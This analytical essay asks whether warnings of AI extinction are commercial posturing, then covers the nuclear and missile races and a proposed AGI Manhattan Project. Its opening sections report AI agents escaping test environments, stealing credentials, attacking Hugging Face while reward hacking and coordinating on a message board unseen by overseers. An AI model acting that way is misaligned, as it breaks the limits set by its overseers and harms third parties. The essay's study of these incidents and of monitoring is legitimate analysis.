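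Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment, Anthropic's and Meta's tests had accidental outside connections, and AISI deliberately allowed outside access. Martin said nobody was watching in any of these cases: "You just don't test without monitoring." The lack of monitoring explains why the misconduct got as far as it did, but not why the models attempted it.

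None of this yields a probability of extinction. The agents stole credentials and some data while trying to pass a test. For AI to kill everyone, a system would have to be far more capable than these agents, its goals would have to lead it to do harm on that scale, and people would have to fail to stop it. The July logs are evidence about an earlier step, whether models will break limits when doing so helps them finish a task. They don't show how often that happens in ordinary use, because both organisations had set up permissive tests. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the most important question for estimating the larger risk.

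One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot". The attack may prove to be the last warning shot, but that is a forecast, and people who accept every fact in METR's account can disagree about it.

Even so, the incidents considerably weaken the posturing claim in its broadest form, which Trump made when he included "all other things bad" in the hoax. Warnings that agents would deceive people and get around their controls could have been invented, but by August 2026 agents had done both, and a government laboratory with no product to sell had recorded some of the cases.

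### The commercial case for suspicion

Some people thought the Hugging Face attack was itself publicity. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes one of them as saying, "This is basically a marketing pitch for their models." The article dismisses the idea because OpenAI had lost control of its models, attacked a business partner and failed to notice for days, and law enforcement had become involved. (Its author discloses that their fiancé works at Anthropic.) Hugging Face also went public five days before OpenAI did, which counts against a stunt.

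A better version of the charge is that the accident was real and OpenAI used it for publicity. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's first statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, the head of information security at the software company Box, wrote that OpenAI was able to show off "unprecedented, frightening capability" while presenting itself as responsible.

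OpenAI's longer account in August supports them to some extent. It describes the models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to break into many systems if safeguards are lacking, which admits a danger but also advertises what the models can do. OpenAI also warns that other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable. That may well be true, but it also suits OpenAI, which Platformer reports has lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models. Platformer reports that Anthropic has lobbied for restrictions on open models too, although Amodei denies wanting to ban them as a category. This partly supports Sacks's theory that warnings serve to hold back competitors who give their models away.

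But Hutchins did not think the danger was fake. His main complaint was that OpenAI was "completely reckless" and had tested powerful models with weak barriers and too little monitoring. Someone who agrees with him about the publicity has a reason to want OpenAI to slow down.

Anthropic has even more money at stake. It went public on 19 November 2026, less than ten weeks after Amodei's September essay appeared. According to the Associated Press, it raised about $81 billion and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Investors can also read a warning that AI may soon be able to take over the internet as a sign that AI will soon be able to do a great deal of valuable work, which Anthropic sells.

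This is a good reason to discount what Anthropic says about how powerful its models are, but a weaker reason to discount its call for limits. People buying shares in a fast-growing company don't usually want to hear that it should improve its product more slowly. An executive who only wanted to impress them could have described the models' power without asking to slow down.

### Witnesses with less to sell

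The warnings began before there was anything to sell, and they don't come mainly from people with something to sell. This suggests that they are not a commercial invention.

Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups of experts, taken in 2012 and 2013, a decade before ChatGPT made chatbots a large business. The experts put the chance that superhuman AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. The sample was far from representative, since two of the groups were people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI, but it shows that the worry was already common in those circles.

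Some of today's executives also held their views before their companies existed. Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post of February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, while working at Google and five years before Anthropic was founded. One problem it covers is "reward hacking", in which an AI system finds an unintended way to get a high score. OpenAI now uses the same term for what its agents were trying to do in July. An early warning can still be wrong, but Amodei's is hard to explain as marketing for a company he had not yet founded.

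Others gave up a job or risked money to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, the New York Times reported that June. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and one of the most cited scientists alive, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%.

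Such people can have interests of their own. A prominent warning brings attention and invitations, and safety organisations raise money from donors who are worried about AI. Even AISI might find it harder to defend its budget if frontier models were harmless. These rewards are much smaller than those the companies are competing for, but a consistent sceptic should take them into account.

Surveys help test the posturing claim because most of the people who answer them are not famous and gain nothing by sounding alarmed. The best-known is the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues, which also produced the 2047 estimate for AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks. The respondents, some from companies and many from universities, had published at leading AI conferences. In answer to one question, which *Views on AI Existential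 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes in full, they estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

Grace and colleagues asked other respondents how likely the same outcome was to result from humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. But loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Since the narrower question got a higher answer, respondents were probably not calculating much. The survey shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but the difference between 5% and 10% means little.

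Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how large such an effect can be. It describes a Harvard event about extinction from AI, where the audience had chosen to attend and so was not a representative sample. Before the event began, the median attendee chose a range of 40 to 60% in answer to nearly the same question.

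*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer survey that covers more kinds of harm, questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. "Catastrophic" here could mean over a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, and a single very bad hurricane can cost that much, so the results are less alarming than they sound beside the earlier ones. With "pragmatic mitigations", the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. The experts therefore thought that precautions would do a lot of good, contrary to what the argument for racing assumes.

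### How much a motive should count

A simple calculation shows how a bad motive affects the weight a warning deserves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is very dangerous, and then an independent expert warns that it is. The expert had an 80% chance of giving this warning if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not. Because the warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, the odds of danger rise from 1:9 to 4:9, and the person's estimate rises from 10% to about 31%.

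Now suppose the warning comes from a chief executive who would give it 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, because it is good for business. That makes the warning useless as evidence, so the estimate stays at 10%.

It does not fall even to 9%, let alone zero, because that would require the executive to be more likely to warn about a false danger than about a real one, and no commercial motive implies that. If someone proved that every warning from Anthropic is marketing, people should ignore Anthropic and would have to form a view from other evidence, such as the July logs. OpenAI's motives could affect which logs it handed over, but not what the agents did.

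The same calculation applies to reassurances from people who profit from speed. If a financial interest disqualifies Amodei's warnings, it also disqualifies these. Nvidia sells more chips if nobody slows down, so Jensen Huang would have a reason to call extinction unlikely whether or not it was, and his 0% gives listeners no reason to change their own estimates. Soon after the Hugging Face attack, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open AI tools for security, which Platformer says people should see mostly as a lobbying effort. Sacks also has a financial interest, as an investor.

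Both sides are more believable when they speak against their own interests. Huang's remark that laboratories should shut down if their experiments are unsafe is more believable than his estimate of zero, because his company would lose chip sales if they closed. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is also more believable because it goes against his own interests.

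### Why people who believe the warnings keep building

An obvious objection is that these executives can't really believe AI might kill everyone, because they would have stopped building it if they did.

Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon did quit. Anyone who looks only at the people still in charge of AI companies will miss those who believed in the risks and quit, because they are no longer in that group.

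Those who stay usually say that stopping alone would achieve nothing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, notes that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. It describes the companies as stuck in a collective action problem, with the same payoffs as the countries in the first section's table. A person can also sincerely believe in a 10% risk of disaster and think the benefits are worth it, even if, as Coxon argued, that may be a terrible decision to make for eight billion other people.

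Still, "someone else would do it anyway" is a suspiciously convenient belief for people who are getting very rich from the race, and it would excuse almost any profitable but harmful job. One way to test whether they mean it is to look at what they ask of governments. A company that races only because its rivals do should want a strong law that binds all of them at once, since it could then stop racing without falling behind.

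Anthropic did badly on this test in October. Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the people who evaluate models would not have needed a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the provision on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

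The draft is better evidence of posturing than the fact that Anthropic still builds AI. A month earlier Amodei had been warning of damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars, yet the draft would make the government wait until disaster is imminent, which may well be too late. But the draft doesn't fit the theory of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted to use rules to hold back small competitors would have asked for strict licensing. Anthropic looks more like a company that wants credit for caution without much interference. Or it may have asked for what it thought this Congress would pass. Amodei's November essay went further than the draft and included a speed limit on AI that improves itself, so what Anthropic lobbies for in future will show which explanation is right.

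### Scepticism that does not depend on motives

Some of the best-informed critics of the extinction warnings don't accuse anyone of bad faith. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it.

They distinguish what AI can do from how fast people put it to use. New abilities can appear quickly in a laboratory, but companies then have to build products around them, and workers and institutions have to change their habits. Factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Slow adoption gives society time to notice and fix problems.

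Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would put AI beyond control. They say the important thing is power, meaning the ability to change the world, and people decide how much of it to give AI. They think a system that pursued its goals in a disastrous way would fail in less important jobs first, so nobody would give it control over something important. The usual story of catastrophe assumes that people would discover the problem only after handing over that control. They don't expect alignment training to make a model safe in every setting, so they would put the defences around it, with limited permissions, constant monitoring and ways to shut it down. They see no sound basis for quantifying the risk of extinction.

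The July incidents fit much of this. Martin's complaint that nobody was watching the tests supports the emphasis on monitoring. An ordinary human check, a maintainer reading a stranger's code, stopped Mythos 5. Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, so defenders benefit from the technology too.

Other facts are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because the research model attacked it during a test, before anyone had put the model to use. OpenAI also had strong reasons to contain its agents, and in late May some of its staff had seen agents using a message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. They rebuilt the system and restarted the tests, and the attack followed within days. OpenAI had the kind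 of warning Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but didn't understand it in time.

A reader who finds Narayanan and Kapoor more convincing than Amodei can reasonably reject a general slowdown. But that reader still has little reason to race, because Narayanan and Kapoor rely on careful testing and monitoring, which a company in a hurry is tempted to rush.

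## The German bomb and the missile gap: racing a rival who was not ahead

The argument for racing depends on having a rival who is also racing. Twice in the mid-twentieth century, some of America's best scientists and strategists were convinced they had one, first Nazi Germany and then the Soviet Union, and both times they greatly overestimated it. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) presents both cases as a warning to people who work on AI. Historians and declassified documents support most of Belfield's account, with some important exceptions.

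### Szilard's fear and the German programme

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If one atomic nucleus could release particles that set off others, a lump of material might explode with enormous force. He kept the idea secret for six years. In the winter of 1938–39, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. Szilard heard the news in New York in January and, according to Physics Today (1976), took his worries to scientists at Columbia University.

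In August 1939 Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, urging President Roosevelt to develop an atomic bomb. *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007) notes that Einstein's letters to Roosevelt mention Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a nuclear physicist with close ties to the German government who would have known that such a weapon was possible. This was evidence that Germany could try to build a bomb, but not that it had decided to.

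The historian Mark Walker, in a summary of the research for the Deutsches Museum, describes a German project in which a few dozen scientists spent the first two years of the war on model reactors and on ways to separate the rare, explosive form of uranium from the common one. In late 1941 the army decided that the work could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian agency. Werner Heisenberg, the project's most famous physicist, then had to win over political leaders. He told them that uranium 235 and plutonium would be explosives "of utterly unimaginable effect", though he did not promise a bomb in time to win the war. He also argued that Germany had to continue because the Americans were probably working on the same thing, just as the Americans cited German research as a reason for their own.

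In June 1942, Heisenberg expressed doubts to a military delegation, and Germany gave up the idea of a bomb, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Belfield writes that Hitler decided against it, which may overstate Hitler's part. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says Albert Speer, the armaments minister, was reluctant even to raise the subject with Hitler without clear results to show.

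Walker says the German and American projects had achieved similar results up to that summer. The United States then built huge factories and a secret laboratory at Los Alamos, with spending that peaked at 0.4% of GDP, while Germany never had a working reactor.

After the war the British held ten German scientists in a country house and secretly recorded them. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, recounts their reactions to the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg said they would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask their government for 120,000 men. Weizsäcker claimed that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, on principle, which his colleague Erich Bagge privately called absurd. Bagge's view is more convincing, since Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, concludes that the project was a real weapons programme and that its scientists knew what they were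 doing. Szilard was therefore right that German scientists understood the weapon and were working towards it, but he was wrong about the scale of their effort.

### Why the work continued

Some evidence that Germany was not ahead was available early. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, says that by summer 1942 a British source at a Norwegian plant knew where the plant was sending its heavy water, a material for reactor experiments. The shipments went to just two German addresses, one of them a physics institute, which suggested, though hardly proved, that the Germans were still experimenting. The British did not tell the Americans, who went on believing that Germany was significantly ahead, as Houghton found in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence.

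The US Army sent a team of investigators, the Alsos Mission, into Europe to find out. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that the Germans had not built a bomb and would not build one soon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. Preston (2017) says the Allies remained uncertain until shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945. Either way, they knew Germany had no bomb before they tested their own on 16 July.

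Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project because the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He had joined so that Hitler could not use one unopposed. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Rotblat was shocked but stayed because, as he says in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. When he learned late that year that they had given up, he asked to go home.

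Security officers then showed his superior a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Poland and give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Most of it was easy to disprove, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed on Christmas Eve, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

Rotblat also reports in *Rotblat Account* why his colleagues stayed. The reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether the theory was right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

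The project had not started for any of these reasons. Fear of Hitler had persuaded people to build laboratories and careers around the bomb, and by the time that fear had gone, the project had acquired other purposes. Szilard stayed and tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In July 1945 he and about 70 other scientists petitioned President Truman not to use it unless Japan had refused to surrender. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching Truman.

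### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched Sputnik in October. In November an official study, the Gaither Report, warned of a "missile gap". If the Soviets got hundreds of ICBMs first, they could destroy most American bombers on the ground and then attack or blackmail a country that could no longer strike back.

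Daniel Ellsberg spent those years at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, working on how to deter such an attack. In his memoir, which Belfield quotes at length, he describes working seventy-hour weeks with colleagues who thought they were saving the world. He and another young analyst did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect a pension. In 1958, he recalls, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade.

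The official estimates were less alarming than that, but still far too high. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a top-secret estimate that the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, predicted 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. It also found no sign of a Soviet crash programme. The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed and thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would have 880 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1964.

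The analysts explained that they had seen missile tests but few missiles, so they worked out what force the Soviets would need to threaten American bases and assumed that the Soviets were building towards something like it. Their estimate of Soviet missiles was therefore based largely on their own idea of what the Soviets ought to want.

In spring 1960 an intelligence working group reported that the only operational Soviet ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam, and told the director of the CIA that this contradicted the estimate. Yet in June 1961 the official figure was still 50 to 100 launchers, according to a document published by the Office of the Historian. The large correction came only that September, when new evidence let analysts positively identify deployment sites for the first time. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the number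 at 10 to 25, though the Air Force still estimated about 50.

Ellsberg later put the number of Soviet ICBMs at exactly four, all at a single site, against about 40 American ones. Belfield mistakenly connects this figure with the June estimate. Even the September estimate was higher than four, though it was still below the American total and allowed that the Soviets might be able to fire only a "token" salvo.

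People on both sides reinforced the error. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force, which stood to operate new American missiles, kept producing the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy attacked the Republicans over the gap, and historians still can't tell how much he believed in it.

According to Ellsberg, the error led the United States to rush missiles into service and distracted him and his colleagues from the dangers of the arms race itself. "Unintentionally, yet inexcusably, we made our country and the world less safe," he wrote. Belfield guesses that the alarm led the United States to build large missile forces about five years earlier. The build-up continued after the error was discovered, as work on the bomb had. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of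 new ‘arms races’* (2022) adds that because of these missiles, a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

Belfield also suggests that the way Washington announced the truth made matters worse. In October 1961 a senior official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly told the Soviets that America knew there was no gap. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and he may have taken the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Nine days after the speech, the Soviets exploded the largest bomb in history. Belfield presents the test as a response, but it would have taken longer than nine days to prepare.

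Ellsberg concluded that the Soviets had never been pursuing world conquest as Hitler had, because they had passed up their only chance to build a disarming force. The September estimate gives a more practical explanation for why they built so few ICBMs. Their first model was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so in about 1958 the leadership decided to wait for a better one. The analysts still thought the leadership wanted several hundred ICBMs. They also confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly within range of Europe. The Soviet threat was real, but the Americans had misjudged which part of it was urgent.

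### Would the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project had its own feared catastrophe. Hans Bethe, who headed its theoretical division, described it in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. At Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked about eight colleagues what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the bomb fused enough of them, the heat might make the surrounding air react too, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

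Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the director of Los Alamos, called this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated that two nitrogen nuclei were "incredibly unlikely" to overcome the repulsion between their positive charges and react. Teller later had Emil Konopinski do a fuller calculation at Los Alamos.

In August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, Konopinski, Teller and a third physicist, Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in a written report. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air has to produce energy faster than it loses it. The energy comes from fusing nitrogen and is lost mainly through radiation from hot electrons, which escapes through the transparent air.

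Where the three physicists were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made the danger greatest. For example, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that met with enough energy would react. The energy losses were still larger than the gains at every temperature. The safety margin shrank when the air was extremely hot, but heating enough air that much would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, a further loss of energy to radiation would have stopped the reaction. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in 1945 that he thought the risk had been greater at the first test, when they had to extrapolate further from known facts.

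In a well-known story, Compton set an acceptable level of risk. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of catastrophe as slightly less than one in three million, and that he said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Bethe replied years later that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere.

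The number has also grown as the story has been retold. Nautilus gives it as three in a million, and describes it as the highest risk Compton would accept, not the odds he calculated. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students, gives three in 100,000, about ninety times Buck's figure. It is hard to see where any of these odds would have come from, since the 1946 report compares energy gained with energy lost and contains no probability of disaster.

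Tegmark and his students call the story apocryphal, but they named their "Compton constant" after it. This is the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence. Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate it rigorously, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. In their paper, he and his students propose estimating it from how well weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. A low constant may not be enough, because the risk returns each time people rely on such supervision. If the chance of permanently losing control is *p* each time, the chance of still having control after *n* times is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% risk once a month, the chance of still having control falls to about 30% after ten years.

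Konopinski had an advantage that Tegmark lacks, because physicists already knew how nuclei repel each other and how hot electrons radiate. They could assume the worst about what they did not know and still get a reassuring answer. Nobody has comparable laws for how a system more capable than its makers will behave. Researchers can measure today's models, but they don't know whether the trends they find will continue in much stronger ones. Assuming the worst about that, as Konopinski did about nitrogen, would not give them a reassuring answer.

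People who look only for the most likely result can also go wrong when the physics is known. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 6 megatons in 1954 and got 15. They had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients, a form of lithium they thought would stay inert. The fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people.

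In 1991 Bethe could call the fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere "absolute nonsense" because he and others had done the calculation. Neither side in the dispute over AI has a comparable calculation.

### The case for racing in 1939

Szilard did not have Goudsmit's findings in 1939. German scientists had discovered fission, and Hitler was about to invade Poland. Even if Szilard had put the chance of a German bomb at only one in ten, a nuclear monopoly for Hitler would have been so terrible that this chance could have justified a very expensive project to prevent it. A reader objected on these grounds that Belfield's essay relied on hindsight, and Belfield agreed that the decision was defensible when the scientists made it. The Bulletin article says the scientists were "surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942. Forty years later, Rotblat could not guarantee that he would act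 differently in a similar situation.

This is the best historical argument for racing. It applies even if Germany was not ahead, but it weakens as Germany's chance of building a bomb falls, and by late 1944 that chance was close to zero. Continuing after that required a different justification, such as the war with Japan.

Whether racing is justified also depends on how dangerous racing itself is. Once the physicists had ruled out igniting the atmosphere, they had little reason to fear that their bomb would destroy its makers by accident. A country that hurries to build AGI could lose control of it, so even a substantial chance that a rival will build it first may not justify hurrying.

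The Manhattan Project, which Americans started for fear of Hitler, did further harm after the war by helping Stalin get the bomb. Soviet spies took much of what they needed from it. Walker thinks that without the German project there would have been no American bomb in 1945, and that without the American bomb the Soviet Union would hardly have made a comparable effort. Belfield estimates that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That is a guess about what would have happened without it, and Stalin might then have built the bomb first.

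### Checking the rival's position

The German case is a reason to ask what China has decided to do as well as what it can do. Belfield suggests watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where the large collections of chips are, and what the government spends. Advocates of racing should also say in advance what evidence would make them slow down, and who would hear about it. Goudsmit concluded in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb, but the people building the American one mostly carried on.

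The missile gap is a reason to count what a rival has built before reasoning about what it must want. Counting may be harder for AI than for missiles, which are physical objects on launchers. The Bulletin article cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that advances in AI are fairly easy to fake, so a country could end up chasing abilities that nobody has. Americans who take every Chinese announcement at face value could overestimate China's AI, just as Khrushchev encouraged Americans to overestimate the Soviet missile force.

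Unlike in the two earlier cases, most Americans who want to race today don't think their rival is ahead, so they are more likely to misjudge how hard China is trying and how fast it is catching up. If the American lead is only a matter of months, as David Sacks estimated, an accurate assessment of it could soon be out of date, whereas the missile estimates took about a year and a half to reflect the evidence from early 1960. Anyone whose argument relies on a race with China should reassess that race at least every few months.

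These two cases cannot show that fears of a race are usually wrong, because Belfield chose them for being mistakes. Readers pointed this out. Belfield accepted the criticism, said the essay was meant as a cautionary tale, and hoped somebody would count how often such mistakes happen.

Americans have also underestimated a rival. Houghton reports that intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders agreed that a Soviet atomic bomb was not probable before 1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949. An American official who had learned from the German case to discount frightening estimates would have been even less prepared for that test.

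## The proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress create and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to AGI. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved, makes 32 recommendations. The AGI program is the first of the ten that the commission considered especially important.

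### What the Commission asked for

The Commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, to the things AI depends on. Suppliers have to fill orders with this rating before any others.

The proposal is less like the wartime project than its name suggests. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would run through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". The recommendation includes no budget, deadline or safety conditions.

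The proposed project's goal is also unclear. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first half of that definition by matching ordinary people, but the second half describes something close to superintelligence, which is far more dangerous and might be much further off.

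The evidence is in a chapter of the full report, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The Commission found that the United States led in AI models and total compute, that it and its allies led in advanced chips, and that the United States and China each had some advantages in data. It described China's record in AI as "mixed success". The chapter also gives examples of what the Chinese state can do when it concentrates its efforts. It cites Project 596, which produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964, and two later research programmes that helped produce a supercomputer that was briefly the world's fastest.

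China can clearly run a crash programme, but the Commission did not show that China was running one for AGI. Its 793-page report mentions AGI only a few times, always when recommending that America race to build it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but nothing in the report supports this. Helberg also had a conflict of interest, because he advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts.

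### What the government did with the phrase

Chris Wright became energy secretary in February 2025 and took charge of the national laboratories, including two that began as part of the Manhattan Project. Three weeks later, he stood outside Robert Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos and told reporters that "AI is the next Manhattan Project". According to Laskey's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*, he said that coming second would be "equally harrowing".

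That Friday Wright was at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the wartime project had enriched uranium. He called for a "Manhattan Project 2" at a news conference with OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. Scientists from nine national laboratories spent the day trying frontier models on their research problems. Wright also planned to promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI, according to WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* recounts that his department later posted on X that AI was the next Manhattan Project and that "THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN".

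In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project. It directed the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, and to use it to train scientific models and AI agents. The aim was to speed up research in fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology and critical materials. The government had adopted the Commission's comparison but not its goal of building AGI, which it left to private companies.

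The Commission's emphasis has also shifted. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026) that Kuiken, in an August 2026 interview, called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation". The two technology chapters of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cover China's use of data and its attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to model weights.

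### The best case for the project

Kuiken told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that America had to be the first mover. He had advised his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was ahead. DeepSeek released a strong model two months after the report came out, which seemed to prove him right.

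The surprise of the Soviet bomb in 1949 also supports Kuiken. If a project takes several years, a country that waits for proof that its rival has started may never catch up. But someone following Kuiken's rule would still expect a surprise and race even if intelligence agencies looked hard and found no Chinese AGI project. American planners reasoned in much the same way during the missile gap.

A stronger argument, which the commissioners did not make to Axios, is that a national project would make AGI safer as well as ensuring that it is American. American companies are already racing one another, and a foreign intelligence service could probably steal their model weights. A national project could guard the weights the way the government guards warhead designs, pool the companies' chips, and remove the temptation to cut corners to release a product before a competitor does.

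Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That answers who should own AGI, but the question was whether its owner could control it. He did accept that there were "definitely risks along the way". Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, said he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead. Neither of them called the risks posturing. They think the risks are worth taking because falling behind China would be worse.

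### Evidence on China's aims

Some Chinese companies do want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, have both said that it is their company's goal. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models perform near the frontier, cost less than American ones and are already widely used across the American economy. It also found that Beijing backs open models with state policy and capital.

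According to the committee, Beijing is doing this to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Beijing can pursue that goal without being the first to build AGI. It needs a cheap product that is nearly as good as the best.

The committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities "extracted from American models". This matters for the premise that China will build AGI anyway. If Chinese developers depend on copying, slower American progress would delay them, and a faster American project would give them more to copy. Copying would also make any American lead short.

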